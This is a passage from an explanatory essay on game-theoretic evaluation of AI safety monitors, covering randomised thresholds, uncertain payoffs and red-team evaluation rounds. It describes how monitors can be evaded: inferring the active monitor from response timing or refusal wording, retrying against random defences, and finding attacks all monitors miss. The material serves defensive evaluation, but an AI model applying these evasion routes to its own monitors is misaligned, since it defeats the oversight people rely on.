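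Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs only threshold rules, which flag a case when the reward an attacker would gain from it reaches a set level. The defender picks the threshold at random. Within the range the defender uses, the probability of each threshold is the increase in reward over the next smaller attack, divided by the penalty for detection. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also finds an optimal defence that chooses at random among threshold classifiers.

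At equilibrium, the attacker imitates ordinary users only among the actions with the highest rewards. In the example, the attacker copies two files 40% of the time, three files 10% of the time, and one file the other 50%. Ordinary users also copy two files four times as often as three. If the attacker copied three files more than 10% of the time, flagging every three-file copy would be worth the false alarms.

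The monitor's TPR at this equilibrium is only 12%. Someone who saw only the TPR might reject the monitor, even though it has cut the attacker's payoff from 3 to 1. The TPR is low partly because the monitor deters the larger attacks that it would catch more often.

The assumption that attackers keep their reward is reasonable when a company reviews conversations later and closes accounts, because the user already has the answers. It does not fit a monitor that blocks an answer before the user sees it. Dritsoula and colleagues give spam as a similar exception, since a spammer gains nothing from a message that the filter hides.

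They also used the game to calculate the value of a second source of information to the defender. It helped most while attackers did not know about it. Once attackers adapted, most of the benefit disappeared, though the defender still did better than with one source. A static evaluation would measure only the larger benefit from before attackers adapted.

### What if the payoffs are guesses?

A defender rarely knows exactly how much harm a missed attack would do, and knows even less about what an attack is worth to the attacker. Ulvila and Gaffney suggest estimating costs from their components. A false alarm takes up staff time and slows the system during the investigation, while a missed intrusion causes damage and requires repair work. They prefer an organisation's own records to industry surveys, but such records may not exist for the most serious harms from AI systems.

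Analysts usually respond with sensitivity analysis, recalculating the result for a range of plausible payoffs. Ulvila and Gaffney found that, for one intrusion detector, if a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, an operator should act on the detector's alarms at any base rate between about one in 15 million and one in 140. A very rough estimate of the base rate is enough to decide whether to act on the alarms, though the best threshold changes within that range.

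Suppose that one type of attack in the two-monitor game does more harm than the other. The table gives losses in units of the harm from one missed type 1 attack.

| Harm of type 2 relative to type 1 | Best probability of choosing A | Worst expected loss | Worst expected loss at 5/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 5/12 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 |

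A random choice is best as long as type 2 does between one eighth and 3.5 times as much harm as type 1. The best probability changes a lot within that range, and an operator who kept the probability at 5/12 when type 2 was four times as harmful would face more than twice the necessary loss. A report should therefore give the game value for several sets of payoffs instead of a single number.

Errors in the detection rates matter less, because if every rate in the table is within five percentage points of the truth, the game value is too. Dritsoula and colleagues found a similar stability for the cost of a false alarm in their model. As that cost rose, the attacker's payoff stayed constant over whole ranges and then jumped, so a slightly wrong estimate of it often makes no difference to the attacker's best strategy.

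### Attacks missing from the game

If the attacker in the two-monitor game finds a third attack type that each monitor catches only 10% of the time, the value falls from 55% to 10%. The calculated value, like a measured TPR, is therefore only an upper bound on the detection rate that the operator's monitors can guarantee.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can calculate the equilibrium over all possible prompts, because their number is unlimited. The framework considers only the current conversation and prompts similar to those in it. It treats the defence as locally stable if an attacker who tries such variations rarely succeeds. This condition is easier to test, but it provides no assurance about other kinds of attack.

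Cárdenas and colleagues assume that a share β of attacks will become undetectable, so they don't have to list the attacks. This assumption covers unknown attacks as long as the evaluator's guess at β is high enough. If all attackers learn an undetectable method, β is 100%, and no threshold would help.

### Is the game too pessimistic?

An equilibrium strategy is designed for the worst attacker, whom an operator may never meet. If 90% of attacks in the two-monitor game were type 1 and attackers never adapted, monitor A alone would catch 83% of them. The random choice would still catch its guaranteed 55%, which is 28 percentage points lower. Cárdenas and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who plans for a pessimistic case that never happens may be using the wrong threshold.

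Dritsoula and colleagues make a related criticism of zero-sum models, which assume that attackers care only about harming the defender. Many attackers want money or information, and an attack that is hard to detect may also be worth less to them. Dritsoula and colleagues' model includes these preferences and gives a less pessimistic result, but it requires the payoffs that are hardest to estimate.

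Attackers may also fail to find their best strategy. Tondi and colleagues note that players aren't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. The defender's guarantee still holds, because an attacker's mistake can't hurt the defender in a zero-sum game. At a probability of 5/12, the two monitors catch 55% of either attack type, however the attacker chooses. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest first identifying attackers who follow a predictable pattern, then using the equilibrium strategy against the rest.

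According to *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), random strategies should work better when the defender has misjudged the attacker. This seems plausible when the defender is wrong about which known attack the attacker will use. But choosing at random among several monitors gives no protection against an attack that all of them miss.

A defender that fails to reach its own equilibrium strategy is a bigger problem. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes training an attacking and a defending language model against each other in a zero-sum game. According to its theorem, the defending model responds safely to every prompt at equilibrium. But an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, as the paper acknowledges, so the theorem does not show that any particular trained model is safe.

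*MAGIC* (2026) objects that even at equilibrium, this guarantee covers only the average score of the responses to a prompt. If 99% of responses score +1 and 1% are dangerous and score −10, the average is still 0.89. The same caution applies to any game value based on averages. For example, the 55% in the two-monitor game is an average over the operator's random choices and does not show whether a particular attack will get through.

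### When the attacker can watch or try again

The guarantee also depends on the attacker not knowing which monitor will check the next case. Differences in response time or refusal wording could reveal this. An evaluator can test for this by asking red-teamers to guess which monitor was running. If they can guess correctly before they choose an attack, the relevant number is the 30% for the best single monitor.

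Repeated attempts weaken a random defence even when the choice stays secret. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who sends the same input again and again. If a random defence stops the input with probability p each time, it stops all N attempts with probability only p^N, whereas a deterministic defence that stops the input once will stop it every time.

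Suppose monitor A always misses a certain attack and monitor B always catches it. Under the random choice, the attack has a 5/12 chance of getting through on the first attempt and a 93% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. If the operator always used B, the attack would never get through. But if the operator chose one monitor and kept it, attackers could work out which one from their failures and switch to the attack type it handles worse.

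In experiments on small photographs, Lucas and colleagues compared a random defence with a version that used the same random numbers every time. The random version's accuracy fell with each repeated attempt, while the fixed version's stayed the same. The researchers recommend avoiding randomness where possible, partly because deterministic defences are easier to evaluate.

Some of their results favour varying the defence. Another defence, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, classified 88% of attacked images correctly when the noise was random and 67% when it was always the same. Rotating through three fixed noise patterns was enough to match the random version. So a little variation did help against a single attack, even though the attacker had full access to the model.

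An operator can use a secret function of the input to choose the monitor, so that an identical request always meets the same one. The attacker could still get a new draw by changing a word. Repeated random checks do help the defender, however, against an attacker who loses everything when caught, as in Collins's model. At a detection rate of 55%, such an attacker would have a 4% chance of surviving four independent rounds.

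### What an evaluator has to measure

To calculate a game value, an evaluator needs a table of detection rates with a row for each monitor setting and a column for each attack type. A setting can be a monitor, a threshold or a combination of monitors. The evaluator also needs the FPR of each setting and an estimate of the harm from each attack type. If the metric is expected cost instead of TPR at a fixed FPR, the evaluator must also estimate the base rate and the cost of a false alarm.

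Suppose all attack types do equal harm. Let qᵢ be the probability of using setting i, and TPRᵢⱼ its detection rate for attack type j. The game value is the largest z for which some set of probabilities satisfies

Σ qᵢ TPRᵢⱼ ≥ z for every attack type j,

Σ qᵢ FPRᵢ ≤ α,

where the probabilities add up to 1 and α is the highest acceptable FPR. This is a linear program, which ordinary software can solve in moments even for hundreds of settings and attack types.

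Filling in the table takes much more work. With ten settings, 20 attack types and 100 attacks of each type, the evaluator needs 20,000 verdicts. Running the same 2,000 attacks through every setting takes the least work, but a real attacker would adapt to the operator's strategy. An attack developed against monitor A may fail against monitor B, so the table needs a separate column for attacks developed against both at once, which may get past either.

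Evaluators can build the table in rounds. They solve the game for the attacks they have, ask red-teamers to attack the resulting random strategy, add any successful new attack types, and solve it again. The value falls or stays the same with each round, provided the monitor settings do not change. When it stops falling, evaluators should report it with the probabilities, the assumed harms, the hours of red-teaming in each round, and what the attackers could see.
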